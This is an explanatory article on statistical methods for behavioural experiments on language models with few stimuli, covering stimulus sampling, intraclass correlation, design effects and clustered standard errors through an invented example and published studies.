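# Statistics for behavioural experiments on language models with few stimuli

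## How a small stimulus-set experiment is built

A large language model is a program that generates a reply to a piece of text, called the prompt. A behavioural experiment on such a model works much like one in psychology. Researchers change one thing about the prompt, hold the rest fixed and record how the reply changes, without looking inside the model. This can show, for instance, whether a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, or whether its advice depends on how someone words a choice. Many of these experiments use very few distinct prompts, sometimes only four or six, and collect dozens of replies to each. The usual textbook formulas assume many separate cases, so analysing such data takes some care.

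### Paradigm, stimulus, condition, sample

The broadest layer is the paradigm, one type of behavioural test, such as pushing back on an answer the model has just given. Each paradigm needs concrete scenarios or questions, called stimuli (many papers say "items"). Each stimulus appears in two or more conditions, which are versions that differ in the factor under study and ideally in nothing else. One stimulus in one condition is a cell of the design. The researcher draws a number of samples for each cell, where a sample is a single reply from the model, normally in a fresh conversation.

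In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, for example, Okumura (2026) tested whether models still warn that correlation is not causation when a manager wants advice. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, report-writing time fell by 40% after adoption, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. One condition asked the model to examine the data academically, and the other asked for a recommendation to present at a management meeting. Four models answered each scenario 10 times in each condition, giving 480 responses. The models raised specific causal doubts in 92% to 100% of the academic replies and in 7% to 18% of the practical ones.

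*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used only four scenarios to study framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. For example, a model might read that a safe programme will certainly save 200 of 600 people, or that 400 of them will certainly die. Each scenario had several wordings and varying amounts of background information, and 30 runs per cell yielded 11,519 choices. Without the background information, all six models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) applied the same design to 14 moral dilemmas, with 30 samples per condition.

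Drawing 30 replies to the same prompt is useful because the model picks each next word, or fragment of a word, partly at random, so a single reply may be quite unlike the typical one. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises prompting studies that draw only one reply for this reason. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but turning it down to zero does not remove all the variation. The psychologist Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that replies can still vary because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how variable the replies are, or as many as it takes to reach a precision fixed in advance.

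### Two outcomes

The first outcome is the model's answer, which researchers usually reduce to whether the reply gave the answer of interest, called the target answer. The share of samples that gave it is the rate for that cell, and a change of answer between two conditions counts as a flip. Recording the answer is easy when the model may only reply with a letter, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. With free text, researchers must first classify each reply. Okumura had Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models under test, grade every reply, including its own, from 0 to 3, and counted a 2 or a 3 as cautious. As a check, Okumura graded 50 replies without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with 90% of them.

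The second outcome is response length, measured in words or in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Length can be a behaviour worth measuring for its own sake, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats it that way. Recording it takes no extra work, but the design has to let length vary. If the model may answer only "A" or "B", there is no variation in length to analyse, and a cap on output cuts off the longest replies.

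### Why there are so few stimuli

Once the code is written, collecting another sample requires only one more request to the model, but writing another stimulus will take someone an afternoon or perhaps longer, because the stimulus has to work in every condition.

Even a small stimulus set can take a lot of work to build. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied whether reading a passage irrelevant to a decision still shifts a model's choice. For one part of the study, they built 24 shopping tasks, each with exactly one correct product. They checked every product against the requirements by hand, then read all 288 snippets of product reviews to make sure none changed the right answer. A small set can still yield many responses. They also used a separate set of 24 everyday decisions, with six prompt formats, two answer orders and 10 samples of each, which produced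 2,880 choices per condition for most of the models.

Even careful matching can fail, and in a small set one poorly matched stimulus can strongly affect the result. Chandramouli and Gernand admit that their two versions of a disease outbreak may not be exact complements, since one mentions only the people saved and the other states that 400 will die. Once two of the models could read background information, the loss wording of this scenario, one of four in the set, accounted for almost all of their remaining framing gap.

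Another, less flattering reason for small sets is that a large number of responses makes a study look large. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) criticises studies that use one moral dilemma to represent all of ethical reasoning. Collecting more responses to the same dilemma does not broaden what the study covers.

### A running example

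The following data are invented. Six stimuli, A to F, each appear in a neutral wording and in a pressured wording that pushes the model towards the target answer. There are 40 samples for each wording of each stimulus, so 480 responses in all.

| Stimulus | Target answers, neutral (of 40) | Target answers, pressured (of 40) | Change in rate (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 36 | +80 |
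| B | 20 | 34 | +35 |
| C | 0 | 6 | +15 |
| D | 6 | 10 | +10 |
| E | 2 | 4 | +5 |
| F | 8 | 7 | −2.5 |
| All six | 40 of 240 | 97 of 240 | +23.75 (mean) |

The last column shows the stimulus-level effects, which are the differences between the two conditions for each stimulus after averaging over its samples. The mean effect is a rise of 23.75 points, but the effects are very uneven. A alone accounts for 32 of the 57 extra target answers, and the effect for F is slightly negative.

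### The statistical vocabulary

In one cell, stimulus B under neutral wording, the model gives the target answer 20 times out of 40. Running the same cell again might give 17 or 24, because the model samples at random. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this randomness. For the average of n independent observations, it is their standard deviation divided by √n. For a proportion p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives √(0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. Four times as many samples would halve it.

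The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so for this cell it runs from about 34.5% to 65.5%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually does contain it is the method's coverage. When the assumptions behind the formula fail, coverage can drop well below 95%, and researchers can't detect this from the interval alone. People also tend to read the 95% as the chance that the next experiment's estimate will fall inside the present interval. Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016) lists that reading as an error, and the real chance is usually much lower.

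A significance test measures how badly the data fit a specific claim, called the null hypothesis. In these experiments, the null hypothesis is usually that the change of wording makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. Stimulus D went from 6 target answers to 10. If wording had no effect and the true rate were 20% in both conditions, a gap of four or more in either direction would occur by chance in roughly a third of such experiments. The p-value is therefore about 0.33, so D on its own is weak evidence that the wording matters.

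A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, say that no interpretation of these concepts is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof. The other assumptions are easy to overlook, and they matter most when there are few stimuli. A tiny p-value can mean that the wording has an effect, or that the test assumed something false about how the data came about.

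The last term is the paired comparison, in which each stimulus serves as its own baseline. Without pressure, the model gives the target answer half the time for stimulus B and never for stimulus C. Comparing pressured C with neutral B would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two questions. A paired comparison removes that difference by comparing pressured C with neutral C.

Chandramouli and Gernand paired their scenarios for the models but not for their 198 student participants. For the models, they wrote a mirrored version of every scenario, so that each topic appeared as both a gain and a loss. The students saw only the original four scenarios, in which the outbreak and a reserve fund were always framed as gains and a storm and a wildfire as losses. Students who had read little background information chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than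 in the loss scenarios. They point out that this gap reflects the topics and their order as well as the wording.

### The tempting analysis

Here is what many people would do with the table. Put all the neutral responses together and all the pressured ones together. The target rate is 40/240 = 16.7% under neutral wording and 97/240 = 40.4% under pressured wording. The standard error of the difference is

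√(0.167 × 0.833/240 + 0.404 × 0.596/240) = 0.040.

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. Here z = 0.2375/0.040, or nearly 6. The corresponding p-value is about 2 in a billion and the 95% interval runs from 16 to 31.5 points, which would look like an overwhelming result in a paper.

The arithmetic is correct, but using 240 as the sample size is doubtful. Given the same totals, the formula returns the same p-value whether the researcher sampled six stimuli 40 times each or 240 different stimuli once each. Most people would trust the second experiment much more as evidence about pressure in general. Similarly, if the researcher drew 160 samples per cell instead of 40 and the rates stayed the same, the standard error would halve and z would rise to about 12, even though the experiment has no new scenarios.

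Okumura's results show the same problem in real data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed causal caution in 60 of 60 academic replies and 10 of 60 practical ones, and a test on those pooled counts gave a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. But the model was cautious in all 10 practical replies to one scenario and in none of the 50 replies to the other five, so the overall rate of 17% describes none of the six scenarios. Okumura reports this breakdown and suggests, after the fact, that the exceptional prompt asked how to judge the matter, while the others asked for a recommendation or a way to justify one. The drop in the other five scenarios is hard to doubt, but it is much less clear what the p-value from the pooled test measures.

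Researchers differ in what they count as an independent observation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter their users, treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent in its tests, while acknowledging that they were not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets out a rule that counts each prompt as one unit, so 195 rows of data from 75 prompts count as 75 units.

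The choice of unit can greatly change an interval's width. Across Zheng and colleagues' 24 everyday decision tasks, reading about other people's failures cut one model's rate of choosing the less cautious option by 50 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues treated the task as the unit, and their 95% interval for the drop runs from 34 to 65 points. If they had pooled the 2,880 choices in each condition, as in the calculation above, the interval would have been less than 4 points wide.

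The invented data leave the same choice open, with 80 responses to each of the six stimuli. Are these 480 observations, or six?

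## Whether the stimuli are the whole subject or a sample of it

Whether the stimuli are the whole subject or a sample of it depends on the estimand, which is the exact quantity the researcher is trying to estimate. The experiment provides 480 observations for estimating how pressure changes this model's answers to stimuli A to F, but only six for estimating how pressure changes its answers to questions of this kind, because it contains only six such questions.

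### One average, two standard errors

The true effect of a stimulus, δ, is the change in its target rate that we would measure with unlimited samples of both wordings. The narrow estimand is the mean of δ over the six stimuli A to F. The broad estimand is the mean of δ over the whole population of stimuli from which these six came. The estimate is 23.75 points for both, but the uncertainty differs by a factor of four.

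For conclusions about only these six stimuli, the only uncertainty comes from estimating each rate from 40 samples. If a stimulus has rates p and q under the two wordings, the variance of its estimated effect is [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/40. For A, with rates of 0.10 and 0.90, this is 0.0045. The six variances sum to 0.036. Dividing by 6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032 for the average effect, so the 95% interval runs from about 17.5 to 30 points.

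To generalise to new stimuli, the analysis should treat each stimulus's effect as one observation, which gives six. The effects range from −2.5 to +80 points, with a standard deviation of 30.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 30.3/√6 = 12.4 points. This standard error already includes the sampling noise, because noise in the individual effects adds to the spread among them. The mean is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, compared with 7.5 when the six stimuli are treated as the whole subject. Even an unlimited number of samples per cell would still leave the standard error at about 12 points.

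The pooled analysis gave 0.040, which is too large for the fixed six stimuli and far too small for the population. The formula would be right if every response came from a different stimulus. For the fixed six, it wrongly counts the differences between their rates as noise, although every rerun would use the same six.

Statisticians treat stimuli as a fixed factor when they want to draw conclusions only about those stimuli, and as a random factor when they regard the stimuli as a sample. *Research objectives*, a guide for linguists, calls the first approach narrow inference and the second broad inference.

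### Two researchers and two word lists

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made this distinction famous in a 1973 paper on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells its central example, which Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Two researchers want to know whether people do a task such as spelling or typing better with nouns or with verbs. Across the whole language there is no difference. The first researcher tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significant advantage for nouns. The second picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) describes the example with 20 words per researcher and warns that anyone who evaluates a language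 system on a single test set can make the same mistake.

Both researchers did the arithmetic correctly. The nouns on the first list probably are easier than the verbs on it, and another group of people would find them easier too. But the significance test allowed only for chance in who took part, not for chance in which words were on the list. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse. Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, credit Clark with the critical point that if the analysis ignores variation among stimuli, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of participants grows.

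In an experiment on a language model, samples take the place of participants. Suppose pressure has no effect on average across all stimuli of some kind, but its effects on individual stimuli are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.29, about what the running example suggests. If a researcher draws six of these stimuli, takes 40 samples per cell and uses the standard error of 0.032, about 62% of such experiments will produce a significant result. With 160 samples per cell the figure is 80%, and with 4,000 it is 96%. The mean effect over the six stimuli isn't zero, so these results are correct for the narrow estimand, but they are false positives if the researcher presents them as a finding about pressure in general.

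Psychologists outside the study of language were slow to treat stimuli as a sample. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complained that researchers study reactions to whole categories of people by showing a few photographs, and seldom account for the choice of photographs in the analysis. A mixed-effects model does account for it, because it is a regression that estimates variation among participants and variation among stimuli together. Wolsiefer notes, in discussing tests of implicit attitudes, that without such a model the results generalize to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

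In "The Generalizability Crisis" (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument well beyond language. He argued that researchers state broad claims in words, then test them with statistical models that cover only the particular conditions they used. Ball and colleagues report Yarkoni's view that confusing fixed with random effects underlies many failed replications in the social sciences.

An experiment on one language model is simpler than these because there is no sample of people to allow for. The researcher only needs to average over the model's samples for each stimulus and treat the six stimulus-level effects as the data. The analysis needs a second random factor only if the researcher also wants to generalise across models, as Benito-Santos and colleagues did when they used nine models to ask whether language models in general perform better in English than in Spanish.

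### The critics

In a 1976 critique of Clark, Wike and Church doubted that a more demanding test could show that results generalize. They preferred to repeat experiments with new materials, and pointed out that experimenters rarely draw their words at random. Clark, Jacob Cohen, Smith and Keppel discussed these comments in the same journal that year, and Cohen also insisted that a random factor requires random sampling. The advice to replicate is sound, but in asking for new materials Wike and Church concede much of Clark's case, because a replication with the same words would repeat any chance effect of the first list.

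Other critics worried that Clark's remedy, which combines the analysis over participants with the analysis over items, would miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests allowing for only one source of chance could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also showed that Clark's remedy was very conservative when the items differed little. The force of the critics' complaint therefore depends on how much the stimuli vary, and it has little force in the running example, where they vary enormously.

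Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) raised the objection most relevant to paired designs in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They argued that the ordinary analysis over participants is often adequate if the experimenter has matched the materials across conditions. A neutral and a pressured version of the same stimulus are about as well matched as materials can be. Many readers concluded that such designs need no allowance for stimuli.

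That conclusion goes too far, because pairing removes differences in the baseline but the effect of pressure can still differ between stimuli. Raaijmakers (2003), in *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, considered the case where only some items show the effect. In a passage that Chang and Lane quote, he called the popular reading "absolutely untrue" and said that such a design "does not eliminate the issue of generality".

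Chang and Lane show the difference with invented ratings of three flavours. Three people rate each flavour as ice cream and three others rate it as cake. In one version of the data, ice cream scores 3, 3.3 and 1.7 points higher than cake for the three flavours. In the other, it scores 1.3 points lower for one flavour and 3 and 6.3 points higher for the others. Each person's average rating is the same in both versions, so an analysis of those averages gives p = 0.001 both times. Treating the flavours as a sample too gives p = 0.019 for the first version and p = 0.18 for the second.

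### Mangoes, peaches and plastic bottles

A psychologist choosing words can partly predict which differences will matter, because common words are easier than rare ones and short words are easier than long ones. Such predictions are much less reliable for language models. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, simple tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting, sorting and multiplying. They ran 500 trials in each condition and collected about 37,000 responses.

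In one task, GPT-4 had to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of the words "mango" and "peach". For lists of 20 it was right 48.2% of the time, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy to 76.2%. Replacing the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. Making "mango" about 70% of the list lowered it to 30.8%, but for lists of 30 the same change raised accuracy from 12.4% to 19.0%. The drop was larger in a sorting task, where GPT-4 correctly sorted 88.3% of lists of 21 numbers but only 15.0% when each number had a person's name attached.

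The lists were a random sample, drawn afresh for every trial from 2²⁰ (about a million) possible lists, so the 4.4-point margin is right for that population, with that pair of words, mix and phrasing. Ball and colleagues call it only a lower bound on the margin of error for counting in general. They can't tell from their experiments how much larger the true margin is, because they chose the few variations by hand. They suggest generating rewordings automatically and measuring the spread.

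GPT-4 is several generations old, and its scores don't show how well current models count, but newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* tested 12 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, while repeated sampling of the same prompt accounted for under 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. The risk in using few prompts therefore depends on which outcome is measured, even when the outcomes come from the same replies.

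The 36% has a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1%, which is very narrow for ten prompts. The researchers computed it by resampling replies within each combination of model and prompt, so it applies only to those ten prompts. Five of the ten use different strategies, such as asking the model to adopt a creative persona, and four make small changes such as spelling errors. A different mix of prompts could have given a very different share. The paper warns of the fixed-effect fallacy, but its intervals treat the prompts as fixed.

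Small edits can also reverse a finding. Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg, who changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" in a set of moral dilemmas to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the preferences that an earlier researcher had reported in GPT models then switched direction.

### Nobody drew these stimuli at random

The standard error of 0.124 assumes that A to F are a sample. The mango lists were a sample, but stimuli like A to F, or Okumura's six company scenarios, were written by hand. Chang and Lane define a random effect as one whose levels the experimenter selects at random. By that definition hand-written stimuli are fixed, so it is hard to say what 0.124 is the standard error of.

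One answer is to treat the six stimuli as if they were a random sample of all the stimuli that someone might have written to the same brief. Statisticians call such an imagined collection a super-population. The researcher assumes that nothing known in advance sets any of the six apart, and that a seventh would be one more draw of the same kind. Psychologists routinely reason this way about people, since student volunteers are not a random sample of humanity. The alternative, using 0.032 to support a general claim, requires the much stronger assumption that unseen stimuli would have the same average effect as these six.

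But no one can list an imagined population or check a sample against it, and "stimuli like these" is defined only by the sample. People also have to judge whether two stimuli are alike, and the mango experiment shows that such judgements can be badly wrong for a language model. At most, 0.124 describes how much the average would vary if the same author kept writing sets of six stimuli to the same brief.

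A second answer is to make the population real. Suppose the researcher writes N stimuli, then picks six of them at random for the experiment. If f = 6/N is the fraction tested, the standard error for the mean effect over the whole pool is

√[(1 − f) × 0.124² + f × 0.032²].

With the results of the running example, it depends on the size of the pool as follows.

| Stimuli in the pool | Standard error of the mean effect |
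|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 0.090 |
| 24 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.120 |
| Unlimited | 0.124 |

The fixed and random analyses are therefore the two extremes of one scale, and doubling the pool from 6 to 12 stimuli already moves the result most of the way from fixed to random. The formula holds only if the researcher draws the six stimuli at random. A researcher who has already written and checked 24 stimuli should probably test them all, with 10 samples per cell instead of 40, which takes the same 480 responses. Drawing from a pool makes more sense when candidates are easy to produce but slow to check, as when a language model drafts several hundred and a person must verify each one before use.

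Researchers who restrict the pool of stimuli can still generalise only to that pool, as *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Psychological Statistics, 2012) argues in reply to Raaijmakers. With machine-written stimuli, the population they can generalise to is whatever that generator tends to write under those instructions.

The third answer is to give up the general claim and report 0.032. The narrower claim is sometimes the one that matters, although Ball and colleagues call the corresponding claim in Clark's example, about particular nouns and verbs, narrow and uninteresting. A company that runs the same six prompts on every new version of its model wants to know about those six prompts. And the change in A alone, from 4 to 36 target answers out of 40, is enough to show that pressure can change this model's answer.

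Lin asks researchers to specify the intended scope of a claim at the outset and then to claim only what they have demonstrated. This is harder than it sounds because the title and abstract must keep to that scope too. "Pressure raises the target rate by 24 points" is a broader claim than "The target rate rose by 24 points across these six stimuli", and it needs the larger standard error even if the methods section says that the stimuli were fixed.

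### Bias in the choice of stimuli

Whichever answer the researcher adopts, the six stimuli may be a biased selection of the questions that matter. Suppose the author's way of writing stimuli would produce a mean effect of m over many stimuli, while the mean over the questions people really ask is μ. The error in the estimate is the chance error around m plus the difference m − μ. The width of a confidence interval is based on the spread among the observed effects, so it allows only for the chance error, and m − μ cannot be estimated from the data.

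In the running example, A and B are questions on which pressure easily sways the model, with an average effect of 57.5 points. The other four average 6.9. Easily swayed questions make up a third of the set, but if they were only a tenth of what users ask, the mean effect in use would be 0.1 × 57.5 + 0.9 × 6.9, or about 12 points, half the reported figure. Writing more stimuli in the same proportions would not correct this. With 60 stimuli and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 3.9 points and the interval would run from about 16 to 31 points, which excludes the 12-point effect in use.

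This kind of slant can arise without dishonesty. People tend to write scenarios in which they expect an effect, and may drop those that showed none in a pilot run. They also borrow well-known examples, such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Lin warns that test items may appear in a model's training data, in which case the answers could reflect recognition of the item rather than the behaviour under study.

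Any correction requires information beyond the table of results. If the researcher kept a record of every draft stimulus and the reason for each one dropped, readers can at least see which way the selection was probably biased. With a log of real user questions, the researcher can draw stimuli at random, or estimate how common each type is and reweight the effects as in the calculation above.

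## Why repeated samples of one stimulus are not independent evidence

The 40 samples of a prompt come from separate conversations and cannot influence one another, so they are independent given the prompt. They are dependent if we treat the prompt as a random draw, because all 40 share that draw.

Suppose the rates in the running example are the true ones, and a colleague picks one of the six pressured prompts at random, does not say which, and runs it twice. Before any reply arrives, each reply has a 40% chance of giving the target answer. If the first reply gives it, the prompt is probably A or B, and the chance that the second reply also gives it rises to 68%. If the first reply does not give it, the chance for the second falls to 21%. But if the colleague reveals that the prompt is A, the chance for the second reply is 90%, whatever the first reply was.

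All 480 samples are independent for the narrow estimand, because the prompts are known, but not for the broad one. Once the first few samples have shown that A is easily swayed, the rest add little new information.

### The variance of an average

Score a sample 1 if it gives the target answer and 0 if it does not. The score of sample j of stimulus i is then

y = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average rate over the population of stimuli, bᵢ is how far the true rate of stimulus i lies from μ, and eᵢⱼ is the chance deviation of a single reply. The between-stimulus variance τ² is the variance of b, and the within-stimulus variance σ² is the average variance of e.

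Averaging m samples of one stimulus divides the variance of e by m. It does nothing to bᵢ, because all m samples share it. Averaging over n independently drawn stimuli then divides everything by n, so the variance of the overall mean is

(τ² + σ²/m)/n.

More samples shrink only the second term, while more stimuli shrink both.

The same result has another common form. Two samples of one stimulus share bᵢ, so their covariance is τ², and each has a total variance of τ² + σ². Their correlation is therefore

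ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

which is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between stimuli. Substituting it into the first formula gives

[(τ² + σ²)/(nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance that nm independent observations would have. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

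For the pressured condition of the running example, the six rates have a variance of 0.136. The average variance of a single reply is 0.131, so sampling noise over 40 replies contributes 0.131/40 = 0.003. Subtracting this leaves τ² = 0.132. Then ρ = 0.132/(0.132 + 0.131), or about 0.50, and the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.50, or about 20. The 240 samples therefore carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The standard error of the pressured rate is 0.150, compared with 0.032 from the pooled formula.

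More samples per stimulus would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is about 12, and the experiment is already close to that limit. Six stimuli give only a rough estimate of ρ, but the limit stays low for any ρ near this estimate.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

Correlations this high are common. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether a candidate answer agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. They calculated it separately for right and wrong candidates, so the difference between those groups cannot explain the high values. Ten verdicts on an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.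 When a statistical model ignored the correlation, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings.

When ρ is 1, every repeat returns the same answer. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, comes close, with 225 short scenarios run repeatedly at temperature zero. Counting the runs separately would raise the sample size from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A weaker correlation can still matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models mention individuals by name, reports ρ = 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, so its 2,400 responses carry about as much information as 407 independent ones.

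The design effect depends on both m and ρ. In Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and compare two models' replies. They hardly ever repeat a prompt, so *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changes its standard errors.

ρ is also not a fixed property of a set of prompts. Under neutral wording, the running example has a ρ of about 0.20, so its 240 samples provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Tasks with equal average scores can also have different values of ρ. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about simple tables than on each question about logical validity, but their scores varied more from one table question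 to the next.

### The design effect for a paired comparison

A paired comparison needs its own intraclass correlation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it as the share of variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. In the running example, we can pair each pressured sample with any neutral sample of the same stimulus and take the difference. The between-stimulus variance of the effect is 0.086 and the within-stimulus variance of a single difference is 0.246, so the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.26 and the design effect is about 11. The 240 pairs therefore give about as much information as 22 independent pairs.

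The standard error of the mean effect is √[(0.086 + 0.246/40)/6] = 0.124, as before. With unlimited samples, it would fall only to √(0.086/6) = 0.120. With 12 stimuli of the same kind and 40 samples per cell, it would be about 0.088.

Applying the design effect of about 20 from the pressured condition to the comparison overstates the standard error, because that design effect also reflects the baseline differences that pairing removes. It would multiply the pooled standard error of 0.040 by √20.5, giving 0.18. If pressure had exactly the same effect on every stimulus, ρ for the effect would be zero. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing models that answered the same prompts. Shared prompts make such a comparison more precise, so a correction designed for comparing different groups of prompts would increase the standard error when it should reduce it.

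### Clustered standard errors

Researchers who evaluate models on large benchmarks meet the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For N scores with mean s̄, the formula is

SE = (1/N) √[Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (s − s̄))²].

The inner sum adds the deviations within one cluster before squaring. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the scores all lie on the same side of the mean, the squared sum is large, which increases the standard error. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ.

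On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the researcher drew independently. In an experiment like the running example, that unit is the stimulus, so each cluster contains all the samples of one stimulus from both conditions.

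With six clusters, the formula gives a standard error that is somewhat too small. For the paired differences it gives 0.113 instead of 0.124, because it in effect divides by the number of clusters, while the usual variance estimate divides by one fewer. The difference is trivial with hundreds of passages but is 9% with six stimuli. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole stimuli, underestimates the standard error by the same factor. When every stimulus has the same number of samples, the ordinary standard error of the six stimulus-level effects is simpler and avoids the problem. Miller recommends the same approach for repeated answers to one question, and warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning that it does not settle on the right value however much data there is.

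Some benchmark reports count only the variation between reruns, σ², and leave out τ². In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined one such case, the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computing tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, overlapped for all 16.

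### More samples or more stimuli

Miller shows how quickly the benefit of repeated sampling shrinks. Suppose the true rates of a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller recommends stopping once σ²/m is much smaller than τ². In the running example, with 40 samples, σ²/m is about 0.006 and τ² is 0.086, so the experiment reached that point well before the 40th sample.

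If the total number of samples is fixed, using more stimuli with fewer samples of each reduces τ²/n and leaves σ²/(nm) unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds the same tradeoff when a researcher draws items from a fixed benchmark. With the running example's variances and 240 samples per condition, the standard error of the mean effect would be as follows.

| Stimuli | Samples per cell | Standard error |
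|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 40 | 0.124 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.090 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.050 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.037 |

Messing compared repeating questions with adding new ones on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the estimated score. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same number of requests for new questions first and then for new prompt wordings.

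One sample per stimulus is the most precise design in the table, and the standard error of the average remains valid. However, the researcher cannot tell whether the effect really differs between stimuli.

The table also leaves out the cost of writing stimuli. If a new stimulus costs as much as k pairs of samples, the best number of samples per cell for a given budget is √(kσ²/τ²). In the running example, this is 40 when k is about 560. An afternoon of someone's time can easily cost more than 560 pairs of short replies, so taking 40 samples or more can be sensible. But with 40 samples, the standard error is still 0.124, and lowering it much further requires more stimuli.

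Extra samples do help when a claim is about only the six stimuli, and how much they help depends on how they are divided among the stimuli. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests Neyman allocation, which gives each question samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. In the running example, neutral B would get about 62 samples because its answers split evenly, and neutral C would get none because all 40 of its replies avoided the target answer. It is risky to infer from 40 samples that neutral C's replies never vary, and the paper's procedure starts with an equal number of samples for every question so that each has some data. Even if the true standard deviations were known in advance, the gain here would be small, from 0.032 to about 0.030.

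### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

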